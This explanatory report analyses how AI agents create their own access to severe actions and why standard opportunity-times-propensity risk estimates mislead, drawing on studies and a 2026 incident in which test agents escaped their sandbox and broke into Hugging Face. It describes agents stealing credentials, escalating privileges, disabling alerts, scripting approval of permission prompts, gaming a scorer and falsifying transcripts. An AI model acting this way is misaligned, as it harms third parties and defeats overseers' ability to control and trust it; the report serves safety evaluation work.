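# Opportunities an AI agent creates through its own earlier actions

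## What a self-created opportunity is

A self-created opportunity is an opportunity for severe harm that exists because of something an AI agent did earlier. An agent can do severe harm only when a severe action is within its reach. Usually the people who deploy the agent provide that access by giving it a tool or an account with broad permissions. Sometimes, though, the agent takes a password it finds, gives its own account more permissions or turns off an alarm, and some steps later it can do things it could not do at the start, or can do them with nobody watching. This is a problem for anyone who tests agents, because in a common kind of test, the testers fix in advance what the agent can reach and then watch what it does with that access.

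### Agents, permissions and oversight

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment by using external tools or communicating with other agents. An agent works in a loop. As *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the agent receives an observation, adds it to its working context (the text the model is given as input) and chooses an action; the environment then executes the action and returns a new observation. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at one task, with all its steps.

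Coding agents are the most familiar case. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI work on developers' machines with access to the files, the network and the shell, the command line through which a user controls a computer. What such an agent can reach depends on its permissions and credentials. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both in its glossary of security terms. A *privilege*, which most engineers would call a permission, is a right that gives its holder access to an otherwise restricted object, state or resource. A *credential* is evidence of a right to credit or authority. For software, this is typically a password, a key or a token, which is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. A service will generally accept a request with a valid token, regardless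 of who sends it or why.

An agent may be able to take an action without being allowed to. Ying and colleagues define the unsafe set as the actions that the agent can execute in a given state but that its operator has not authorised. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the harm of an agent's action lies in this gap between the authority the action exercises and the authority the user granted. A command to delete a user account has the same text whether or not anyone approved the deletion.

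Oversight is whatever lets people notice what an agent is doing and stop it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly complete example, because the company had paused internal access to a long-running model and rebuilt its safeguards before restoring access. A monitor now reads the whole run as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the agent's actions and decide whether to let it continue. Logs, approval prompts and ordinary system alerts are simpler forms of oversight.

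### What makes an action severe

A severe action is one that stands on a list, fixed before the evaluation, of actions whose harm is large or hard to reverse. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging how agents behave under risk, contains five questions that help in drawing up such a list:

- How harmful is the thing the action directly does? A transfer of $500,000 is worse than one of $500.
- How many people, files or services does it touch?
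- How sensitive or defenceless is whoever bears the harm?
- How much else depends on the component that the agent acts on?
- Can anyone restore the earlier state afterwards?

An action's severity is separate from whether it was authorised. Ying and colleagues built test tasks in 16 areas of office and technical work, each with one action that the agent had no authority to take. Almost anyone would list permanently purging records as severe, but not moving a calendar meeting, even though the agent had no more right to do it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) makes a similar distinction, scoring how flagrant misbehaviour was separately from how consequential it was. Fixing the list of severe actions beforehand also prevents an evaluator from adding to it later to fit a run that ended badly, or removing actions from it to excuse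 one.

### The usual split

Evaluators commonly divide the risk of a severe action into how often the chance arises and how often the agent takes it:

**severe-action rate = frequency of opportunity × propensity given opportunity**

The probability that a run contains a severe action is P(S) = P(O) × P(S | O), where S is a run that contains a severe action and O is a run that contains an opportunity. An opportunity here means a situation in which the agent could carry out a severe action within a stated small number of steps. No severe action can happen without an opportunity, so the equation holds exactly. People use it because they can estimate the two factors in different places.

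Computer security analysts use a scheme that predates AI agents, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. As *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes it, the scheme uses a conversion rate to get from the frequency of threat events to the frequency of loss events. For agents, the conversion rate is propensity, the tendency to take an action when able to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour and distinguishes them from capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing propensities.

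To measure propensity alone, a tester can supply the opportunity. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this with simulated tools that stand in for dangerous capabilities, so that a model which misuses one has shown a choice and nothing about its skill. Ying and colleagues did it by switching an unauthorised but workable action on or off. In their main experiment 600 of 1,200 runs contained such an action, and 193 runs ended in an unauthorised effect that nothing had interrupted, all of them among those 600. The frequency of opportunity was therefore 50%, the propensity 32.2%, and their product, 16.1%, is the overall rate. (That the other 600 runs contained no violation is close to true by construction, since those agents had no forbidden action to execute.)

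Suppose the same kind of opening appears in only 2% of a company's ordinary runs (an invented figure). The expected rate is then 2% times 32.2%, or about 0.6%, which the company can calculate without waiting for an accident.

Even this simple use needs care, because propensity changes with the circumstances. In that experiment, agents that could still read their operator's prohibitions violated them in 9.3% of the runs that offered the chance. The rate was 55% when the software that shortens an agent's history had dropped the prohibitions from its summary. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) refers to propensity "under deployment conditions". A tester who knows the conditions can try to reproduce them. The forecast has a harder problem if the 2% also depends on what the agent does.

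*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a related formula with the same weakness. It gives the probability of at least one harmful action in a run of T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the hazard at each step. With an invented hazard of one in a thousand, the probability is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. The formula correctly shows that risk rises with the length of a run, but it keeps h the same at every step, even though an agent that obtains an administrator's password at step 14 is more dangerous at step 15 than it was at step 13.

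### Given and self-created opportunities

An opportunity is given, rather than self-created, if it is present from the start of a run or arises without any act of the agent. For example, Qu and colleagues asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and a third held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the password file. Each agent could delete files from its first step, so none of them had created the opportunity through its earlier actions.

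For comparison, in an invented case, a company's nightly backup keeps failing, and an engineer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent has read-only access, so it can look at the company's systems but cannot change them. At step 14 it finds an administrator token in an old script. At step 19 it uses the token to grant itself a write role, which lets it change and delete data. At step 23 it mutes an alert. At step 41 the job needs more disk space, and the agent deletes a customer database to free some.

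Deleting a customer database is on the evaluator's list of severe actions, and here it is about as severe as it could be, because the backups that might have reversed it have been failing. The agent had no means of deleting the database for the first 13 steps, then created the means itself. A careless person had left the token in the script, but the opportunity still counts as self-created because the token was of no use to this agent until the agent picked it up. The creation event is the recorded step at which an agent's action creates an opportunity. Whether that is step 14 or step 19 depends on how many steps from the deletion the evaluator still counts as "within reach", which exact rules need to define.

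This run fits the usual split awkwardly. It contains one opportunity and one severe action, so it adds to both factors, and the same agent created the opportunity and took the action.

### Three ways to create an opportunity

The backup agent's action at step 14 is an example of *acquiring credentials*. Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (the document that sets out a new model's test results) that when the model lacked credentials for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for them among the resources it could reach. Lim and Neo tested similar behavior by continuing 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked the agent to submit its work. The agent's own credential failed, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Three models used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions. Those figures probably understate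 how willing the models were, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential.

*Widening permissions* means changing the rules for an account, a file or a process instead of borrowing someone else's identity. The write role at step 19 is an example. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the agent had to edit a file that the system had marked read-only, and the three models got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, correctly identified a flag that someone had set to make the file unchangeable, cleared it, and continued for about sixty more messages without locking the file again or telling the user it was unlocked. The same actions would be more serious on a production database than on a source file.

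Muting the alert at step 23 is an example of *disabling oversight*. It makes people less likely to notice the deletion in time, although the agent can do nothing that it could not do at step 22. This can greatly increase the harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats reversibility as the chance that someone detects the damage multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. To illustrate with invented values, suppose the alert gives a 90% chance of timely detection and the staff can repair the damage in 80% of the cases they detect. They then recover 72% of the time. If muting the alert cuts detection to 30%, they recover 24% of the time.

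The last two kinds can overlap, because some safeguards both block an action and report it. Anthropic describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that started a second agent and wrote a script to simulate the keypress that approved that agent's permission requests. This removed a human check and widened what the second agent could do. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents by attacking them, puts escalating privileges and disabling a security control under a single heading, "privilege override". A single heading is enough for counting how often agents exceed their authority, but estimating harm requires separating the two, because a new permission mainly affects whether the severe action can happen, while a disabled alarm mainly affects whether anyone catches it.

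### Creation without a plan

The backup agent took the token and the write role to repair a backup, as the engineer had asked. The shortage of disk space came later and gave the agent a new reason to use access it already had. There is no need to assume that it took the token at step 14 in order to delete the database at step 41.

Some evidence suggests that agents commonly gain extra access in this way. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case the reviewers saw, it used the resulting internet access only to complete its task. Lim and Neo distinguish overeagerness, in which a model oversteps while pursuing the user's goal, from scheming, in which it pursues a goal of its own. Li and Zhao suggest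 a more mundane mechanism. Tools with narrow powers tend to require details, such as which folder or account to use, while tools with broad powers require few or none, so the easiest call to make is often the one that carries the most authority.

The access remains whatever the agent's motive. *CreepScope* (2026) uses the term "privilege creep" for authority that an agent still holds after its last need for it, and measures it in "capability-steps" by counting the unneeded capabilities within reach at each step. In its test sequence, two of the permission policies left an average of 13 capability-steps, while a policy of leasing permissions one step at a time left none. The paper is concerned with an attacker who takes over a later step, but an agent that changes its mind about what the task needs could use the same leftover capabilities.

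A real incident from April 2026 resembles the invented one, though the order of events is different. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent was doing routine work for PocketOS, whose software serves car rental businesses, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, then searched the code for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion wiped the production database. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and its representative, Crane, says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that nobody there knew it could also delete production volumes. In the invented case, the backup agent already had the means to act more than twenty steps before it had any use for them.

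## Incidents and tests in which agents created their own access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They started with almost none of the access they needed. OpenAI later published a technical report that dates the steps by which they acquired it, often to the minute. One piece of access led to another for more than three weeks, whereas in most controlled tests an agent oversteps once or twice.

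### The test and the access it supplied

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a flag, a piece of data hidden in the system it is attacking. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

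The task therefore included attacking the target program but nothing else. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI gave it a command line, some programming tools and a login to a package server, from which it could install software. The server was an in-house copy of a product called Artifactory, and many agents shared one login.

The table lists the main steps by which agents extended this access. *Given* access came from OpenAI. *Found* access was already exposed, such as a password that someone had published by mistake. *Made* access was closed to the agents until one of them got past a control or exploited a flaw. Both found and made access count as self-created.

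| Date (2026) | Access | Given, found or made |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 26 | Shared login to the package server | Given |
| June 26 | Administrator credentials for the package server | Made, starting from the shared login |
| June 26 | A persistent account on the package server | Made, using the administrator credentials |
| July 8 | The public internet | Made, through the rebuilt package server |
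| July 9 | Root access to the machine around the sandbox | Made, by two agents independently |
| July 10 | 14 Hugging Face user credentials | Found in a public dataset |
| July 11 | Hugging Face production credentials | Made, by getting a server to disclose them |
| July 11 | Commands on a production worker, later on 41 | Made |
| July 11–12 | Administrative access across several clusters | Made, using credentials taken from workers |
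| July 19 | Administrator access to the package server, again | Found key material, then made a new credential |

### From a shared login to the internet

An agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file it could not reach, and on May 12 it left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had the file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, until they were using the server as a message board. The shared login already let agents write to the server, so OpenAI had unintentionally given them a way to communicate without exploiting a flaw.

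On June 26, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared login into administrator credentials. Another agent then used the credentials to create an account that would outlast that agent's run. (OpenAI's narrative mentions one such account, but its table of events lists two, made nine minutes apart.) Over the next week, agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server itself.

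On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents continued until July 4, when the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. Responders then discovered the unauthorised account, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server. Testing resumed on July 7, and new runs no longer received the shared login.

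Just after midnight on July 8, agents used a different flaw to reach the public internet through the rebuilt server. A July 7 list of the access agents had been given would have correctly shown that it was narrower than in June, but would have shown very little about what they could reach a day later.

On July 9 an agent obtained root access, which means full control, over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. That night a second agent independently did the same and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went around them through the package server. It needed both root access and the package server to reach the internet. Agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login requirement, and used it to relay later attacks.

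At least one opportunity that agents began working on that day had no known effect. They got the package server to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one, so any test machine that fetched the trusted image would have run theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had fetched the image. A count of only severe actions would omit this incident.

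### Inside Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on the message board. For that agent, the access counts as found. Agents that later read the post could use the credentials without searching for them. Whether their opportunity counts as given or self-created depends on the rules for access passed between agents.

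Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its internal files. These files included credentials for the production environment, the live systems behind the company's service. The agent read files but ran no commands. Other agents repeated the technique and shared a production credential on the board. A separate run picked up that credential and used it to obtain others for cloud storage.

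Later that day an agent confirmed that it could run commands on a production worker, one of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, but it did not run any. Soon afterwards another agent used the same route to run commands there. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of one of its agents executing its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

For these two agents, an evaluator's findings depend on where the evaluator sets the boundaries of a run. Suppose the list of severe actions includes running code on another company's production server. The run in which an agent confirmed the route then contains an opportunity but no severe action. The later run contains the severe action, but if its agent learned of the route from someone else, that run's log may not show the opportunity arising.

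Running the command was harmful, and it also made further access possible. By that evening an agent had built a tool for sending instructions to compromised workers remotely, and agents eventually ran code on 41 of them. One agent used its access to a worker to gain root access on the machine running it. Shortly before midnight an agent used a credential taken from a worker to get into the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines run as a unit. This gave it an administrator's view of one cluster but no ability to change anything. Early on July 12 agents started their own privileged programs in two connected clusters, which showed that they could now make changes too. The agents had gone from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

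Some attempts to gain further access failed. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a worker and obtained temporary credentials, which let it read information about that worker's machine. When it tried to read more widely, Hugging Face's controls blocked it. Other agents downloaded four private code repositories and a user's private 731 MB file.

### Key material left on the server

On July 13, agents went back to OpenAI's package server, stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials, and forged a credential. Six days later, in a separate test run, agents from a different internal model found the key material and code for forging credentials in a part of the server that anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators. OpenAI points out that agents that could forge a new credential at any time did not need to maintain hidden access.

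Agents in the run then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud environment. That day, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Unusual activity involving the package server triggered an alert, which led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

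Earlier agents had stolen the key and left it exposed. The model that picked it up had taken no part in the theft, but it could skip the hardest step. To an evaluator who saw only the July 19 log, the exposed key would look like a careless administrator's mistake.

### What METR and Redwood found in the transcripts

OpenAI was reporting on its own failure, although it hired outside security experts to check key findings. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, provide a second source on the agents' reasoning. They sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The researchers read messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

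Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

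Very few agents did the original work. According to Wijk and colleagues, one that called itself 38148c found the Hugging Face credentials and, about 19 hours later, devised the malicious dataset. (They report that it found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.) Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others interrupted their work to use it. Testing single agents in isolation could show that they very rarely create their own access and still miss this kind of danger, because one success was enough to supply the others.

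Some agents accepted failure in their own tasks to help the others. To learn how the test was marked, some set up scripts that would send information to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. Others risked crashing the program they were supposed to attack, hoping to find out how to replace it with an easier one. These agents often sought access for others to use, although evaluators usually assume that an agent seeks it for itself.

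#### Why they did it

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive one.

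The agents saw Hugging Face as a place to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, with several labels allowed for each. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but on both accounts the agents broke into another company to pass a test.

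#### Agents that held back

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another saw that someone had uploaded malicious datasets, judged the activity harmful and took no part in it.

A third agent is more useful for thinking about how often agents use the opportunities they create. It had stolen a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's worker machines, and it decided on ethical grounds not to do either. It kept using its other stolen credentials.

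An agent found email credentials in the hijacked Modal application and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but agent 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. 38148c had itself started the attack, using stolen credentials and a malicious dataset.

Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. They searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did.

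#### Altered transcripts

The agents' concern about the scorer also led them to tamper with the record of their own behaviour. After breaking out of their containers, the software enclosures they worked in, they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contain output that agents falsified this way. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

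The agents almost always meant to mislead a machine and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, though the technique would work against either. Setting it up left visible traces, but afterwards an agent could have done what it liked with much less chance of discovery. This makes it a case of disabling oversight, even though few agents wanted to escape human attention. A log that agents can alter is therefore a poor place to record creation events.

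#### How far the inquiry reached

Nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 to July 13. The administrator access of June 26 fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 7, and the events of July 19 were outside their remit. They had no access to OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The best-documented steps inside Hugging Face therefore have some support from two sources, while the evidence for the beginning and end of the incident comes mainly from OpenAI.

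The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. They corrected the errors they noticed and expect that others remain.

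OpenAI had also withdrawn the research model that did most of the damage, so the investigators could not run it. This prevented the most informative experiment, which would have been to restart the model from an earlier step with some piece of access removed and see whether it found another way. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders affected some of their editorial judgments.

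The transcripts also can't be used to estimate how often agents in general create their own access. Most were found by searching for agents that had used the message board, which selects for agents that had already strayed. Over 90% of agents joined the attack, but that figure covers only those that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. It would be far too high for a typical ExploitGym agent, let alone an agent doing office work.

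### Smaller cases

OpenAI also reviewed the training of the models involved and found agents creating access when much less was at stake. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specific last-updated time, but the site offered no way to set that time. After exploring its environment, the agent discovered that its browser had root privileges. It used the browser's existing privileges to give itself root access, then changed the time.

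Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. It exploited a flaw in the setup to write files to where the library was stored, then accessed the original program and copied it exactly.

Both agents received a reward for the result, and training tends to strengthen whatever earns a reward. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of models from one training run and found that such out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. The run contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. A creation rate measured on an early version of a model could therefore understate the rate in the version people eventually use.

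On May 26, in an unrelated research run, agents that had been given web browsing through a controlled channel found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository, and one agent then set up a small relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's platform. This happened weeks before the main incident, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected.

Counts from a fixed number of runs are rarer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs in its cyber tests. About 8% of runs were affected, with an average of nearly two such actions in each. Dividing 19 by 122 would give almost 16%, about twice the actual share of affected runs. Even the 8% doesn't measure how often agents created opportunities for severe actions, because an unsanctioned action may not make a severe one possible.

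All these agents were in training or under test, where the usual safeguards may be absent. After the July attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. If that holds up, the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. The remaining risk still depends on the starting rate. In a hypothetical case where the rate started at 50%, a hundredfold fall would leave one run in 200, which is a lot for a company that runs thousands of agents a day.

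### Whether the agents were seeking power

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, summarises a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power" outside artificial scenarios.

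The attack on Hugging Face came after that statement and, on the evidence so far, does not clearly contradict it. The agents gained a great deal of power over other people's systems, but when they explained why in their reasoning, it was mostly for the test they were working on. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the scorer seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its searches there found nothing useful.

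Agents created accounts designed to persist, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be worth having for the benefit of their peers, with no particular use in mind. An agent that collects access because it might be useful later is already doing part of what people fear from an agent that seeks power for its own sake. It is hard for an outside observer to tell the two apart until the agent has a reason to use its access.

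METR's August investigation does not settle the matter, because the agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier statement. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. METR's statement may still be true as worded, but it offers limited reassurance to someone estimating how often agents take severe actions, since agents that were mostly trying to find out how a test was marked ended up with administrative access to another company's clusters.

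## Why separating opportunity from propensity becomes circular

Most of the access in the Hugging Face attack came from the agents' own actions, so how often such an opportunity arises depends partly on how those agents behave. The usual split treats that frequency as a fact about the environment, separate from the agent's propensity. When agents create opportunities, their behaviour also determines which runs contain one, and the evaluator measures propensity in those runs. The evaluator therefore can't estimate either factor without knowing something about the other.

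### The severe-action rate as a sum over situations

An agent passes through many situations in a run and might take a severe action in any of them. To get the severe-action rate, take every possible situation, multiply the chance that the agent reaches it by the chance that it takes a severe action there, and add up the results:

**severe-action rate = Σ d(s) × π(severe | s)**

Here, a situation s is everything that has happened in the run so far. The term d(s) is the probability that a run reaches s with no severe action yet, and π(severe | s) is the probability that the agent's next step is a severe action. A run has at most one first severe action, so the sum doesn't count any run twice.

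The formula is a special case of one from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) write an agent's expected reward as the sum, over all states, of how often the agent visits each state times the average reward for what it does there. (A reward of 1 for the first severe action and 0 for everything else gives the formula above.) They write the visiting frequency as d with a superscript π, where π is the agent's policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each state. The superscript means that the policy affects how often the agent visits each state, as well as the average reward there.

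Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the backup agent opens the old script in half of its runs, takes the token in 40% of the runs where it sees it, and grants itself the write role in half of the runs where it has the token. It then holds the write role in 10% of its runs. If training halves how often it takes the token when it sees it, that share falls to 5%, although the company has changed nothing in its systems.

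The difficulty remains despite the main theorem in the same paper, which gives the effect of a small change in policy on the expected reward without a term for the change in how often the agent visits each state. The theorem still accounts for that change, because it weights each action by all the reward that tends to follow it. The weight on taking the token at step 14 therefore includes any reward from a deletion at step 41. A propensity measured only at step 41 leaves out this effect of the earlier action. The theorem also concerns small changes in policy, whereas safety training can change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

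### Risk models that fix the chances in advance

Separating opportunity from propensity works well when a tester supplies the opportunity, as Ying and colleagues did. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents act against their operators' interests, treats opportunity as part of the scenario, and its developers wrote a threat and an opportunity by hand for each industry it covers.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) separates opportunity from propensity using games in which a model can break a public promise. The researchers list the possible combinations of announcements, put one model in each scenario, and calculate how often it tells a certain kind of lie when the scenario allows one. No model can change the scenarios it receives, so all of them face the same opportunities and the comparison is fair. Another of the paper's measures, the missed-opportunity rate, gives a less fair comparison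 because it covers only the scenarios in which the model stayed honest, so each model's lies remove cases from the denominator.

Models of risk in deployment often make a similar assumption without a tester there to enforce it. For example, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives every step of a run the same chance of harm, or hazard. This can distort forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent obtains dangerous access at step 100 in 10% of its runs, and then has a 1% chance of a severe action at each later step. Of its 200-step runs, 6.3% will include a severe action. A constant hazard chosen to match that figure gives 3.2% for 100-step runs, where the true rate is zero, and 12.3% for 400-step runs, where the true rate is 9.5% and could never exceed 10%.

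Nagaraj and Lee warn that evidence about the hazard is thin and goes out of date. They also warn against multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of harmful actions as if the three were independent. In their simulated example, the true expected loss is 2.1 times that product, because an outside attack makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses detection and widens the agent's reach at the same time. An agent that picks up a password and mutes an alert can produce the same pattern without an attacker, so a correction that accounts only for attacks would miss it.

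Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a risk model based on the Hugging Face incident itself. It multiplies the probabilities of five stages:

- the agent takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score
- it escapes its containment
- it gains usable access
- it keeps that access for long enough to act
- nobody detects it in time

The model therefore includes the creation of access, which many risk models leave out. Across 100,000 simulated runs for each set of controls, incidents occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls and 0.3% of runs with strong controls at every layer. The researchers chose the inputs by judgement and say the percentages have meaning only within the model.

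The simulation fixes the strength of each control at the start of a run, so it cannot represent an agent that weakens a control partway through. Suppose an agent has a capability of 0.6 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, monitoring has a weakness of 0.2, and authorisation has a weakness of 0.5 (invented inputs). The published equations then give an 8.6% chance that the agent both keeps its access and escapes detection. If the agent uses its new access to switch off the monitoring, the monitoring weakness rises to 1 and the chance rises to 31.6%.

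Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the stages may depend on one another more strongly than their equations allow. Their example is one misconfiguration that weakens several controls, a fault that would exist before the run began. They also varied every coefficient by up to 25% in 300 repetitions, and layered controls performed best in all of them. This is some reassurance about the coefficients, but every repetition kept the same structure, so the test can't show what happens when an agent weakens a control during the run.

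### Three models in the wrong order

An invented example shows how badly the usual split between opportunity and propensity can mislead. An evaluator runs each of three models 20,000 times. In 5% of the runs, an opportunity is already present, and every model uses 2% of these opportunities. The models differ in the other 95% of runs. Model A creates an opportunity in 10% of those runs and uses 20% of the opportunities it creates. Model B, which is model A after safety training, creates one in 2% and uses 60%. Model C creates one in 50% and uses 5%.

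| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given opportunities | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe actions using them | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Self-created opportunities | 1,900 | 380 | 9,500 |
| Severe actions using them | 380 | 228 | 475 |
| Severe-action rate | 2.0% | 1.24% | 2.48% |
| Severe actions per opportunity | 13.8% | 18.0% | 4.7% |

The last row is the pooled propensity, which combines given and self-created opportunities. It ranks the models in reverse order of harm. B looks worse than A even though safety training reduced severe actions by 38%, because the training reduced opportunities by a larger percentage. C looks best despite causing the most harm, because it gains access in half of its runs and usually doesn't use it. A developer could improve a model's score by training it to gain more access that it doesn't use.

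A test that supplied only opportunities like the given ones would also fail here. All three models would score 2%, even though 92% to 96% of their severe actions follow from opportunities they created themselves.

The choice of denominator can decide which model gets the closest attention. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest updating the estimated likelihood of a threat as (α + events) / (α + β + trials), where α and β represent beliefs held before seeing the data. They describe trials as the number of "trials or opportunities", but those two counts rank these three models in opposite orders. With invented starting values of α = 1 and β = 99, counting runs as trials gives 2.0% for A, 1.2% for B and 2.5% for C, while counting opportunities gives 13.4%, 16.8% and 4.7%.

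Tripathi and colleagues offer the update as an example and leave the choice of estimator open. They also keep hard rules separate from estimated risk, so an action that policy forbids would stay forbidden even if its estimated risk were low. But they would use the estimates to set thresholds for review, and a company that counted opportunities would give C the lightest review of the three.

### Four numbers instead of two

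The repair is to separate the runs that have a given opportunity from those that don't. Let g be the share of runs with a given opportunity and u_g the use rate in those runs. In the remaining share, 1 − g, let c be the creation rate and u_c the use rate for self-created opportunities. A run with neither kind of opportunity can't contain a severe action, so it adds nothing, and the total is:

**severe-action rate = g·u_g + (1 − g)·c·u_c**

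For model A this is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1% plus 1.9%, which is 2%. The formula assumes at most one opportunity per run. If a run has several, the evaluator has to define the use rates as the share of runs with an opportunity that later contain a severe action, or the total will be wrong.

With four numbers, the evaluator gets the right ranking and can see the reasons for it. B improved only because its creation rate fell from 10% to 2%, even though its use rate tripled. C's low propensity is a low use rate, and its creation rate is very high.

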